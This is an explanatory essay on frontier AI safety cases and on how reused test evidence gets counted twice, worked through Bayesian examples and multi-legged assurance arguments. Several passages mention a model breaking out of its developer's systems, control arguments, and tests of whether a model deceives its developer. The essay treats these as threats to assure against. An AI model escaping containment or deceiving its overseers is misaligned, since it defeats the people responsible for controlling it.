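# Reusing evidence across AI safety arguments and the risk of counting it twice

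## What is a safety case, and how does evidence get reused in one?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and offshore oil installations for decades. Since 2024, AI developers and government researchers have been adapting the method to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Typically, the developer writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to release a model. An independent reviewer then checks it before it goes to the decision-makers.

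An AI developer writing a safety case already has a lot of evidence, such as tests of what the model can do, tests of how well the company's computers resist intruders, and figures on customer satisfaction. Little of it was produced to show that the model is aligned, meaning roughly that it does not pursue harmful aims of its own. Evidence reuse means citing evidence for a claim, system or purpose other than the one it was produced for. Reuse saves work and is often sound, but it also makes double counting easy. Double counting happens when the same information raises confidence in a claim more than once, as if it came from separate sources.

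### Claims, arguments, evidence and scope

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components of a safety case: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the top claim, and a claim is a statement about the system that is either true or false. In their sketch for a current model, the top claim is that the chance of the system causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is below one in ten million per year. No test can check that claim directly, so the writer breaks it into smaller and smaller claims until each is specific enough to assess with evidence, such as a test result, a document or an expert's judgement. The argument explains why the smaller claims, if true, are enough to establish the larger one. The scope is the set of conditions under which the safety case holds, for instance that users reach the model only through an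 interface the developer runs.

The developer bears the burden of proof, so reviewers treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces them. Test reports alone are not a safety case, because they lack an argument for why those tests are enough.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work through the steps on a narrower question, whether a model could make cyberattacks much easier. They make a vague claim testable in two ways. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, here one claim for each important kind of attack. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about a similar thing, so that "the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities in real software" becomes "the model fails this set of vulnerability-finding exercises". Decomposition is sound only if the list of attacks is complete, and substitution only if the exercises resemble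 the real work. Goemans and colleagues write such conditions into the case as sideclaims. They also record defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an item of evidence or a step of the argument.

Sideclaims matter a great deal when a developer reuses evidence. Citing an old test report for a new claim leaves the report's findings unchanged but requires a new sideclaim, the condition that links those findings to the claim. Unless the safety case states this condition, a reviewer can't check whether it holds.

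Most safety cases include a diagram, usually in one of two notations. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which began at the University of York in the early 1990s, uses rectangles for claims (goals), parallelograms for the reasoning between them (strategies), and circles for references to evidence (solutions). It has other symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), from the safety consultancy Adelard, has only the three elements in its name. Goemans and colleagues chose CAE because newcomers find it easier to read.

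There is some disagreement about whether the middle element, the argument, must always be stated. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, a short guide to the notation, treats it as optional where the intended audience already understands the reasoning. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise the cyber template for omitting it at one point, where evidence alone supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. Their criticism seems right at least for reused evidence, since someone who cites a customer survey to support a claim about alignment needs to explain how the survey supports it.

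The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) allows one document to support several goals, though the writer should point each goal to the relevant section. The standard's example is a fault tree, an analysis that traces how combinations of failures could lead to an accident. Its conclusions support the claim that a hazardous failure occurs about once in 100,000 hours, and its introduction supports the claim that the analysts followed the company's standard. Both claims support a higher claim that the system meets its failure-rate requirement. This reuse is legitimate because the first claim gives the result and the second gives a reason to trust it. The standard also forbids loops, so no goal can support itself indirectly, but its core rules do not stop a writer from using the same finding in two branches that both support the top claim.

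### From power stations to AI models

Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance had mostly meant following design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules did not push companies to think through the safety of their own systems as a whole. To make a safety case, a company has to do that thinking and show it. Feakins and colleagues say safety cases were first formally introduced in the British nuclear industry in 1965. It is hard to establish whether they make anything safer. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they do, though practitioners mostly think so, and some critics say that they give false assurance.

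In March 2024, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) brought the idea to frontier AI and set out four kinds of argument that a developer could make. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model lacks the capability to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. In a control argument, the claim is that the restrictions and monitoring around the model prevent it from causing one. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the model could cause a catastrophe but claims that it will not, because it reliably behaves as intended. A deference argument relies on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned trust as advisers. In October, Buhl and colleagues proposed how companies and regulators might use safety cases. The UK's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, set up a research programme on them, and several of its staff co-wrote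 the cyber template. Anthropic and Google DeepMind added safety cases to their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers explain how they assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models.

By September 2026 the discussion had moved from release back to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues, and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". According to a Chinese-language news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the document should cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring together, and a colleague who did not help write it should produce a dissenting report. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes a similar mix of alignment work, sandboxing, blocking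 safeguards and monitoring from training through to release. When a single case covers all of these, evidence about security and evidence about alignment appear in the same document, and it is natural to reuse one in arguing for the other.

Feakins and colleagues criticize how safety cases for AI have developed. They argue that an aerospace system is safe to deploy because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. In their view, AI developers tend to write safety cases after training, and these amount to an argument that the developer looked for problems and found none. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this criticism, but it matters for reuse because a case written late has to rely on whatever evidence exists. The GSN standard includes a procedure for working upward from finished reports to claims, which it recommends only to people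 with experience of writing such arguments. For each piece of evidence, the writer considers what claim it supports and why someone carried out the analysis.

### Four kinds of evidence

The reason for the original analysis is a good way to sort an AI developer's files.

Alignment evidence is about what the model will try to do. A typical example is a test that gives the model a chance to deceive its developer and records whether it does.

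Capability evidence is about what the model can do. When gathering it, testers usually want the model's best performance. Clymer and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the model on the task (training it further on worked examples) before concluding that it can't do the task.

Security evidence concerns whether thieves can steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and whether the model can leave the computing environment where its developer runs it. Feakins and colleagues point out that in other industries safety cases and security cases have mostly been separate documents. In AI they mix from the start. Clymer and colleagues include the claim that outsiders cannot get at the weights among the assumptions a developer has to justify before making any claims about how the model behaves.

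Product-quality evidence, such as satisfaction ratings, error rates and complaints, helps show whether the model serves its users well. Goemans and colleagues list user satisfaction metrics as one form of evidence a safety case can use, along with mathematical proofs and expert opinions.

The sorting is by purpose because a test's designers choose its tasks, scoring and amount of effort to suit a particular question. Those choices may suit another question badly, but a test can serve two purposes well if its designers had both in mind.

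Developers have a particular reason to reuse evidence across these kinds of argument, because they increasingly need evidence that a model will not cause harm, while much of the existing evidence is about whether it can. The field learned to produce capability evidence because inability arguments came first and rely on it. But *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) argues that inability and control arguments both depend on the model's capabilities staying below some threshold, and that both will fail for sufficiently advanced systems. Developers will then need trustworthiness arguments, for which Buhl and colleagues, writing in 2024, saw no well-established methods.

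### Four practices that are easy to confuse

In an invented example, a developer has a model called Heron and one test report about it. The testers gave Heron a hundred practice computer networks to break into, and it broke into four. The developer commissioned the report to find out whether Heron could help criminals attack companies, so the report is capability evidence.

Suppose the developer cites the report for the claim that Heron cannot break into a well-defended company network, and cites it again elsewhere in the safety case for the claim that Heron could not break out of the developer's own systems. This is not double counting, because each claim draws on the report once. But the report may support one claim well and the other poorly. Heron attacked the practice networks from outside, whereas it would start inside the developer's systems, perhaps with the passwords it needs for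 its daily work. And if the report turns out to be wrong, both claims lose their support at once, which matters if the case later offers them as separate reasons to believe a broader claim.

For the claim about breaking out alone, the case cites both the test report and Heron's system card, the document that the developer published with the model. The system card gives the result as four networks out of a hundred. It describes the same hundred attempts as the report and adds no information about Heron that the report lacks. This counts one item twice for the same claim, which is the definition of double counting. A reviewer who treats the references as separate will end up more confident than the hundred attempts warrant, possibly by a wide margin.

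In a subtler case, the developer hires an outside firm to repeat the exercise. The firm builds sixty networks, uses its own staff, and finds that Heron gets into two of them. However, it borrows the developer's agent software, the program that passes Heron's commands to the test machines, and that software cuts off any command that runs for longer than thirty seconds. Many intrusion tools need longer, so both low scores may come from the cut-off and have little to do with Heron. The two results therefore share a hidden source. The outside test still makes it less likely that the developer's hundred networks were unusually hard or that Heron had a run of bad luck, but it adds no evidence about whether the agent software held Heron back. Citing both tests as if they were fully separate is partly double counting, and the extent depends on how likely the shared fault was. The double counting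 is also much harder to spot than in the system card case, because the two reports have different authors, tasks and numbers, and only someone who asks how each team ran its test will find the connection.

A year later the developer trains Heron 2 and, since testing is expensive, cites the original report in the new safety case. This is a result carried over from an earlier model. One report supports one claim, so nothing is counted twice, but what was true of Heron may not hold for Heron 2. The GSN standard lists evidence from a different version of the system as a common shortfall, and recommends acknowledging it honestly and narrowing the claim. Buhl and colleagues include an expiry condition in their sketch of a safety case. The case allows for a set amount of further training and a year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software, and beyond that the developer has to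 write a new one. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, add that a company building on another firm's model may not know when the model has changed.

Some carried-over results probably go out of date faster than others. Newer models can usually do more than older ones, so a finding that Heron could not break in is weak evidence about Heron 2, whereas a finding that Heron could break in would have been fairly good evidence that Heron 2 can too. A safety case can also combine these practices. If the developer runs a small fresh test on Heron 2 with the old agent software and cites it next to the old report, the case has both a carried-over result and a hidden shared source.

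A developer who wants to reuse evidence has to check both whether it is relevant to the new claim and whether it adds anything to what the case has already counted, because evidence can pass one check and fail the other. Heron's system card was as relevant to the claim about breaking out as the test report was, but it added nothing to the case. The old report, cited alone for Heron 2, didn't duplicate any other evidence but may have been irrelevant.

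## How much confidence does double counting add that is not there?

Suppose a reviewer has no idea whether a model is safe, and so puts the probability at 50%. The developer runs a test that a safe model always passes and an unsafe model passes 30% of the time. The model passes, so the reviewer should be more confident that it is safe. The reviewer can calculate how much more confident to be with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

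The rule is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 80% is odds of 4. With C for the claim, E for the evidence and a vertical bar for "given", the rule is:

odds(C | E) = odds(C) × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 1 divided by 0.3, or about 3.33. The odds therefore rise from 1 to 3.33, a probability of 76.9%.

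Now the model passes a second test with the same pass rates. If the reviewer multiplies by 3.33 again, the odds come to 11.1 and confidence to 91.7%. But this second multiplication is only valid if the two results are conditionally independent. Among unsafe models, those that pass one test must be no more likely than the rest to pass the other, and the same must hold among safe models. For the unsafe ones:

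P(E1 and E2 | not C) = P(E1 | not C) × P(E2 | not C)

In the example, 30% of 30%, or 9%, of unsafe models pass both tests.

The word "conditionally" matters because passes are correlated even when the tests have nothing in common. Before any testing, the reviewer gives the model a 65% chance of passing a test. After one pass, the model is more likely to be safe, so the reviewer raises the chance of passing the next test to 84%. This correlation is harmless, but there is a problem if unsafe models that pass one test are more likely than other unsafe models to pass the second.

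Citing Heron's system card alongside the test report it summarises is the extreme case of double counting. If the report records a pass, so does the system card, whether or not the model is safe. Once the report is counted, the system card therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, and confidence should stay at 76.9%. A reviewer who mistakes the system card for a separate test would raise confidence to 91.7%, reducing doubt by nearly two-thirds, from 23.1% to 8.3%, with no new evidence.

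### When two tests share a flaw

Most double counting is partial. Suppose the two tests share a flaw that lets 20% of unsafe models pass every test of this kind. If unsafe models still pass each test 30% of the time overall, the other 80% must pass each test 12.5% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

The share of unsafe models that pass both tests is now 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125², or 21.25%, compared with 9% if the tests were independent. The likelihood ratio for the pair is 1 / 0.2125, or 4.7, and confidence after two passes is 82.5%. The arithmetic is the same if the flaw is a single fault, like the thirty-second cut-off in Heron's agent software, and the reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance it is present.

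| Tests passed | Confidence if the tests are independent | Confidence if they share the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 82.5% |
| 3 | 97.4% | 83.2% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 83.3% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 83.3% |

More tests of the same kind cannot raise the reviewer's confidence that the model is safe above 83.3%, because the unsafe models that benefit from the flaw pass all of them. These make up two-thirds of the unsafe models that pass one test and 94% of those that pass two, so further tests can only rule out the remaining 6%. After ten passes, a reviewer who assumes the tests are independent puts the chance that the model is unsafe at about six in a million, when it is really one in six.

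In the first row of the table, each test on its own looks the same in both columns, so checking the tests one at a time will not reveal the shared flaw. A developer could find it by running both tests on a set of models it knows to be unsafe and counting how many pass both. About 9% would suggest that the tests are independent, and about 21% would suggest the shared flaw. This only works if the known models are unsafe in the same ways as the ones the developer is worried about.

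If a developer starts from even odds that a model is safe, repeating one kind of test can raise its confidence to at most 1 / (1 + f), where f is the share of unsafe models that the flaw lets through. Reaching 99% requires f to be about 1% or less, and reaching 99.9% requires about 0.1% or less. At those levels of confidence, the chance of a shared flaw matters far more than the number of tests.

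### Evidence that would be surprising

A different kind of evidence adds much more confidence than another test with the same flaw. If the flaw does not affect the third item in the example, and unsafe models again pass it 30% of the time, confidence rises from 82.5% to 94.0%. A third test with the same flaw would raise it only to 83.2%.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, derive a general rule for this. Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of the research institute SRI, have worked on software assurance for decades. They show that a second item of evidence multiplies confidence by

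P(E2 | C and E1) / P(E2 | E1)

The second item therefore helps most when it would be surprising given only the first, but unsurprising if the claim is true. In the example, the top of the fraction is always 1 because a safe model always passes. The bottom is 84% if the tests are independent, 93% if they share the flaw and 100% for the system card, so confidence grows by a factor of 1.19, 1.07 or not at all, respectively. After a run of passed tests, another pass is unsurprising, and Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for a different kind of evidence, such as static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it.

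They also warn against judging evidence by how confident one feels after seeing it, since the confidence may have been there already. If a developer was 95% sure that its model was aligned before reading a customer survey, and is still 95% sure afterwards, the survey has added nothing, even if the 95% looks impressive next to it in the safety case. The likelihood ratio avoids this problem. I. J. Good and Alan Turing used its logarithm to weigh evidence in wartime codebreaking. On that scale, the weights of independent items add up, so counting an item twice adds its weight twice.

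Menon, Hawkins and McDermid (2009), in *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a paper on the British military safety standard of that name, define terms for the factors that influence assurance and use sample discussions to show how those factors can interact. Independence, the factor that matters most for double counting, comes in two kinds. Items of evidence are conceptually independent if they rest on different underlying theories, as testing and mathematical proof do, and mechanistically independent if they apply the same theory in different ways, as two separately built test suites do.

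In the example, mechanistic independence protects against mistakes in one team's tasks or scoring. It does little against a false assumption behind both suites, such as that models behave in tests as they will in use. Conceptual independence protects better against such errors, but a test and a proof may still both start from the same mistaken description of what the system should do.

Several pieces of evidence can together give a claim more assurance than any one of them would alone, and how much more depends on how independent they are. Two runs of the same test suite are not independent, so a developer who treats them as reinforcing each other is double counting. With conventional software, the second run will usually just repeat the first result. Language models are partly random, so a second run helps rule out a lucky score, but it has the same weaknesses in its tasks and scoring as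 the first.

An assessor can also double count a single item of evidence by crediting one merit under two headings. Suppose an assessor rates the outside firm's test of Heron highly for trustworthiness because the developer did not run it, and then rates it highly for independence for the same reason. That one fact has raised the test's score twice. This is probably harder to catch than a duplicate citation, since the test is cited only once.

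### Combining doubts

Bayes' rule requires a likelihood ratio for each item of evidence, and few safety cases include these ratios. Assessors are more likely to have a confidence figure for each argument leg. A leg is one line of reasoning, with its own evidence and assumptions, offered alongside others for the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give formulas for combining these figures. Assurance 2.0 is their stricter method for writing assurance cases, which include safety cases and cases for other properties such as security.

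They picture all the ways in which a claim could be false as an area, with the more probable ways taking up more room. Each leg of the argument removes part of the area. Confidence in a leg is the share that it removes, and doubt is the share that it leaves. With two legs, A and B, the total removed is the sum of the two shares minus their overlap, which would otherwise count twice:

conf(claim) = conf(A) + conf(B) − conf(A and B)

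The difficulty is in estimating the overlap. If the legs are independent, B removes the same proportion of what A has already removed as it does of everything else, so the overlap is conf(A) × conf(B). The formula then reduces to what Bloomfield and Rushby call the product of doubts:

doubt(claim) = doubt(A) × doubt(B)

One example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, meaning code that should never run but might if something else went wrong. Testing gives 95% confidence in the claim and static analysis gives 90%, leaving doubts of 5% and 10%. Multiplying these doubts gives 0.5%, which corresponds to 99.5% confidence in the claim.

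That result assumes the legs are independent, which the safety case should state as a sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply the result by the assessor's confidence in that sideclaim, so if the assessor is 90% confident that the two legs are diverse and independent enough, confidence in the claim drops to about 89.5%. They say diversity adds little when confidence in the sideclaim is low.

But 89.5% is lower than the 95% that testing gave on its own. At face value, this means the developer would be better off dropping the static analysis. Under this method, adding a second leg as good as this one lowers confidence unless the assessor is at least 95.5% sure the two legs are independent.

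The multiplication goes wrong because it gives the argument no credit at all in the 10% of cases where independence fails. In those cases the testing is still there. If it still gives 95%, the calculation should be

0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95% = 99.05%

or about 99%. This is still cautious, since it assumes that without independence the static analysis adds nothing. On the other hand, testing may not keep its 95%, for example if independence fails because both legs rely on the same false assumption. The 89.5% is best read as a floor, and it is not a figure to compare with confidence in testing alone.

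Where nobody knows how two legs are related, Bloomfield and Rushby use the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, which hold for any degree of overlap:

max(conf(A), conf(B)) ≤ conf(claim) ≤ min(1, conf(A) + conf(B))

Combined confidence is at its lower bound when one leg removes only doubts that the other has already removed, and at its upper bound when the legs overlap as little as possible. Two legs at 49% each give 74% if they are independent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that there is more room for this kind of error when confidence in each leg is low. That is true in percentage points, since the range for the legs at 95% and 90% is only 95% to 100%. But the remaining doubt for those legs could be 5%, ten times the 0.5% that the independent calculation gives, and a tenfold error matters a great deal when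 the harm is a catastrophe.

Bloomfield and Rushby see little use for the case where one leg of an argument lies wholly inside another, except as a conservative lower bound. The case seems more important for reused evidence. A report and the system card that summarises it are an example, and the lower bound gives the right answer for them.

The product of doubts can also count the assessor's starting opinion twice. Bloomfield and Rushby have assessors use the likelihood ratio to judge the evidence, but the formula uses P(C | E), the probability of the claim after seeing the evidence, which includes whatever the assessor believed beforehand. Suppose the assessor was already 80% confident (odds of 4). Testing alone would raise the odds to 19 (95%), a likelihood ratio of 4.75, and static analysis alone would raise them to 9 (90%), a ratio of 2.25. If the two are conditionally independent, Bayes'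 rule gives odds of 4 × 4.75 × 2.25, or about 43, which is 97.7%. The product of doubts gives 99.5%, because both figures include the original 80%. The correct doubt is 2.3%, more than four times the 0.5% that the product gives. The two methods nearly agree when the assessor starts at 50%, so the error comes from strong prior opinions, which developers often have about their own models.

All of this applies to legs that each support the claim on their own, not to steps that must all succeed. Bloomfield and Rushby take an AI example from Barrett and colleagues, who considered a claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI function out of service within a week. The developer has to detect a new kind of attack, revise the safety case and then take the system offline, with estimated confidence of 48%, 81% and 56% in the respective steps. Each figure is the confidence that a step will succeed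 if the earlier ones have, so confidence in the claim is the product of the three, about 22%. Someone who mistook the steps for separate legs and multiplied the doubts would get 96% confidence.

For more complex dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to those it influences, with a table of probabilities for each. In their example, engineers derive both the software and the test oracle (whatever decides if a test result is correct) from one specification. A mistake in the specification can produce both faulty software and an oracle that approves of it. Bloomfield and Rushby say the example's numbers were "plucked from the air". With those numbers, faulty software passes 33% of the time and correct software 98.5% of the time, a likelihood ratio of only 3. Confidence that the software is correct is 99.5% after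 a pass, but the same numbers imply it was already 98.5% before any testing. If the developer first has to show that the specification is easy to test against, faulty software passes 13% of the time and the ratio rises to about 7.5.

### Should anyone trust these numbers?

In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve proposals for calculating confidence in a safety argument. Where they could, they reproduced each proposal's worked example, changed some of the inputs and checked whether the answer still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found a case where it didn't. The other three had no suitable example. Graydon and Holloway think nobody should base a decision to deploy a system on these techniques, at least without much better evidence that they work.

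Zhao and colleagues proposed a Bayesian network for the argument that a system is safe because the developer has eliminated hazards A and B. In the original example, with 85% confidence that the list of hazards was complete, the network gave 89.5% confidence in safety. When Graydon and Holloway cut confidence in the list to 0.1%, confidence in safety fell only to 86.4%. They point out that it is implausible that anyone who completely distrusted the hazard analysis would be 86% confident in the system. Confidence stayed high because a table in the network gave at least an 80% chance that the premises were adequate, even with an incomplete list. Zhao and colleagues had described this table as very arbitrary.

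Graydon and Holloway also complain more generally that there are no trustworthy data on how strongly a given kind of evidence supports a given kind of claim, so the inputs are guesses. They add that few of the proposals explain what decision should follow from a given result, and that a precise-looking figure may win more trust than an equally uncertain judgement in words. They suggest some tests that a method should pass. It should give similar results when different people apply it to the same argument, and when it is applied to different but acceptable arguments about the same system. Systems with high scores should also have fewer accidents. Repeatability alone is not enough, since a method that always reported "medium confidence" would be perfectly repeatable.

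Bloomfield and Rushby reply that most of the counterexamples come from using one calculation both to decide whether an argument is sound and to measure how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people first look for defeaters and check the logic, then calculate confidence only for arguments that pass. Nobody could accept a sideclaim with 0.1% confidence, so the case would be rejected before that calculation. Their formula also gives better results on this example. It multiplies the 90% confidence that the hazards are gone by the confidence in the list, which gives 76.5% for a list at 85% and 89.9% for a list at 99.9%.

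This answers that counterexample well. Multiplying is right for a list of hazards, because eliminating A and B shows very little if there may be a hazard C. It was wrong for the independence of testing and static analysis, where a false sideclaim removes only some extra confidence and the rest of the argument still holds. Bloomfield and Rushby nevertheless apply the formula to all sideclaims. They conclude that their method is not susceptible to Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, but their own example, unchanged, produces the same sort of implausible result, in which extra supporting evidence lowers confidence.

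Bloomfield and Rushby are less convincing on another objection, which is closer to double counting. Suppose two subclaims cover separate parts of a claim, one with 95% confidence and the other with 50%, for an average of 72.5%. Dividing the first into ten smaller subclaims, each at 95%, raises the average to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new. They call this contrived, arguing that if a developer split one test campaign into ten, an assessor would have less confidence in each part than in the whole, so the total would not change much. That seems right if the assessor knows the ten parts came from one campaign, but the assessor may well not know this if they arrive as ten reports with different titles.

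The wider complaints mostly stand. Bloomfield and Rushby offer no experiment showing that assessors who use their method agree with each other, or that the results predict failures. They acknowledge that practitioners showed little enthusiasm for quantitative methods in several surveys and interviews, and hope that simpler calculations in a supporting role will win some of them over. The lack of data is surely worse for AI, which has no long record of accidents to compare the scores with. A statement such as "we are 99.5% confident that this model is aligned" should not be taken literally, whichever formula produced it.

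Comparisons are much more reliable. The reviewer in the first example can conclude that there is a limit to how much confidence repeated testing can add without knowing that the shared flaw affects 20% of unsafe models. Any percentage above zero creates a limit, and trying 5% and then 30% shows how much the limit depends on the percentage. The Fréchet bounds require no estimate of dependence, though they still require a confidence figure for each leg. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend "what if" exercises of this kind, and say that the relationships between the numbers matter more than the values.

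*Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) uses numbers in this way. The work was prompted by a real case in which someone discovered, after a developer had issued a safety case, that a piece of test equipment had been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every result obtained with it, but those results were scattered across the argument, and nothing in its tree-shaped diagram connected them. To find such connections in advance, Hobbs and colleagues took an example railway system with 42 items of evidence and recorded who had produced and approved each item, when, and with what equipment. A program then lowered confidence in every item that shared a suspect factor and recalculated confidence in the top claim.

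One person in the example had approved a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all of the other verification reports, and casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%. Hobbs and colleagues give this figure to two decimal places despite warning against spurious precision a few pages earlier. Their defence is that they treat confidence levels as starting points to vary, and look only at ratios between the results. Even if the exact figure is wrong, the size of the drop is reason enough to check whether she read the reports.

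## Why do separate arguments fail together?

When one argument leaves too much doubt about a claim, engineers often add a second and call the combination a multi-legged argument. For the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor, one leg might use test results and the other a mathematical proof that the program matches its specification. British standards for defence software and air traffic systems have recommended such arguments, but Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright point out in *Confidence* (2007) that the standards give no guidance on how much a second leg adds. The amount depends mostly on whether one mistake can undermine both legs.

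### What more testing cannot fix

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, made a first attempt at the mathematics. Their main example is the claim that a protection system fails on fewer than one in a thousand demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. Observing 4,603 test demands without a failure gives 99% confidence in the claim, but only if the test demands resemble real ones and do not influence each other.

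The claim can therefore be false for two reasons. The assumption may hold and the system may simply have been lucky in the tests, or the assumption may be wrong. Let α be the chance that the claim is false given good test results and a true assumption, and let p be the chance that the assumption is false. The assumption holds with probability 1 − p, which leaves doubt α. It fails with probability p, and Bloomfield and Littlewood cautiously count the claim as false whenever that happens. Adding the two gives

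P(claim false | evidence) ≤ α(1 − p) + p

If α and p are both 1%, total doubt is just under 2%, about twice the doubt from the test results alone. Further tests without a failure reduce α but do not change p. With p at 10%, no amount of testing can raise confidence above 90%.

Similarly, testing Heron on more practice networks would not remove the doubt about the thirty-second cut-off. Littlewood (2007), in *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, conjectures that doubt about assumptions is generally harder to deal with than weak evidence. That seems right, since a developer can usually run more tests.

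### What a second leg adds

Now suppose that α and p are both 10%. One leg gives a doubt of 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1, or 19%, so confidence is 81%. The developer adds another testing leg with the same figures but a different assumption. Let r be the chance that both assumptions are false. If at least one of them is true, Bloomfield and Littlewood leave doubt at α, and if neither is, they count the claim as false:

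P(claim false | both sets of evidence) ≤ α(1 − r) + r

This has the same form as the bound for one leg, with r in place of p, so all the benefit comes from r being smaller than p.

| Chance that both assumptions are false | Chance that one is false if the other is | Confidence from two legs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 81% |
| 5% | 50% | 85.5% |
| 1% | 10% | 89.1% |
| 0% | 0% | 90% |

If the chance that both assumptions fail is 1%, they fail together as often as independent assumptions would, and the second leg removes nearly all the doubt that came from assumptions. If it is 10%, they always fail together and the second leg adds nothing. Likewise, the outside firm's test of Heron does nothing to reduce doubt about the cut-off.

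Bloomfield and Littlewood first derive this formula for a case in which the two assumptions are never both true, which is impossible if each is 90% likely. The formula also follows from giving two sound legs no more credit than one, the rule they use when they turn to independent assumptions. This rule is harsh because two sound tests usually tell an assessor more than one. At the other extreme, they calculate that confidence would be 97.2% with independent assumptions if two sound legs made the claim certain, which they call perhaps unrealistically optimistic.

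A middle course is to treat chance errors in the two tests as independent, so that two legs with sound assumptions leave a doubt of 10% × 10%, or 1%. If the assumptions are also independent, total doubt is the product of the two legs' doubts, 19% × 19%, or 3.6%. If the assumptions fail together 5% of the time, total doubt is 6.9%, of which five percentage points come from the shared failure. Better testing in either leg would hardly reduce it.

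Combining a testing leg with a proof gives much higher confidence. The proof shows that the program has no faults, provided that the formal specification captures what the engineers wanted. If that assumption is 90% likely to hold, the proof alone gives 90% confidence, and testing alone gives 81%. Together they give 98.1% if the assumptions behind them are independent.

Only part of the rise from 89.1% to 98.1% comes from the difference between testing and proof. The rest comes from the proof being the stronger argument, since a sound proof rules out a lucky result. The 98.1% figure also depends heavily on the two assumptions failing independently. If they fail together 5% of the time, the same reasoning gives 94.5%, and if they always fail together it gives 90%, no better than the proof alone.

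Bloomfield and Littlewood do not expect the two legs to be independent. If engineers discovered that their tests did not represent real use, they would reasonably wonder whether they had misunderstood the system in other ways, including when they wrote the specification. Evidence for one leg can also affect the other. A single failure in testing would refute the proof's claim that the program has no faults, leaving only the testing leg. That leg could still reach its target at 99% confidence if the system also handled 6,635 demands correctly.

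In principle, a developer could choose assumptions that are less likely to fail together than independent ones. Bloomfield and Littlewood think this might be easier for arguments than for systems, because people may understand the weaknesses of their arguments better. The developer would probably have to assume less in each argument, and so would need more evidence to reach the same confidence.

### When good results lower confidence

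Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, studied testing and proof in more detail with a Bayesian network. The unknowns in their network are how often the system fails and whether its specification and the test oracle are correct. They consider the best possible evidence, which is no failures in testing and a successful verification of the program against its specification. As pessimistic simplifications, they assume that a wrong oracle never reports a failure and that any program passes verification against a wrong specification.

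The model has twelve adjustable numbers. Littlewood and Wright varied, among other things, how likely the specification and oracle were to be correct, how strongly doubts about the two were correlated, how reliable verification was and how many tests the system passed. In a favourable case, each leg alone left a doubt of 12% and the two together left 4.5%, a large improvement, though multiplying the doubts would have given 1.4%. In a less favourable case, the specification and the oracle each had a 20% chance of being wrong, and when one was wrong, the other was also wrong half the time. Verification alone left a doubt of 12%, testing alone 7.4%, and both together 6.2%, so verification added little to testing. When they strengthened the correlation between specification and oracle errors further, testing alone left slightly less doubt than both legs together.

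Littlewood and Wright found a more dramatic example, in which adding a successful verification to successful tests lowers confidence. An assessor begins 80.0% confident that the system meets its target. Successful verification alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 tests without a failure would alone raise it to 99.96%. With both, confidence is 96.7%. Adding the verification to the tests therefore raises doubt from about 0.04% to 3.3%, an almost ninetyfold increase.

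A program can pass verification either because it is good or because the specification is wrong. In this example, the assessor believes that perfect programs are rare and that verification against a correct specification catches almost every imperfect one. A pass is therefore more than a hundred times as likely if the specification is wrong as if it is correct. The assessor's probability that the specification is wrong is 0.04% after the tests, and the pass raises it to 3.7%. The assessor also believes that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, in which case the tests provide no evidence.

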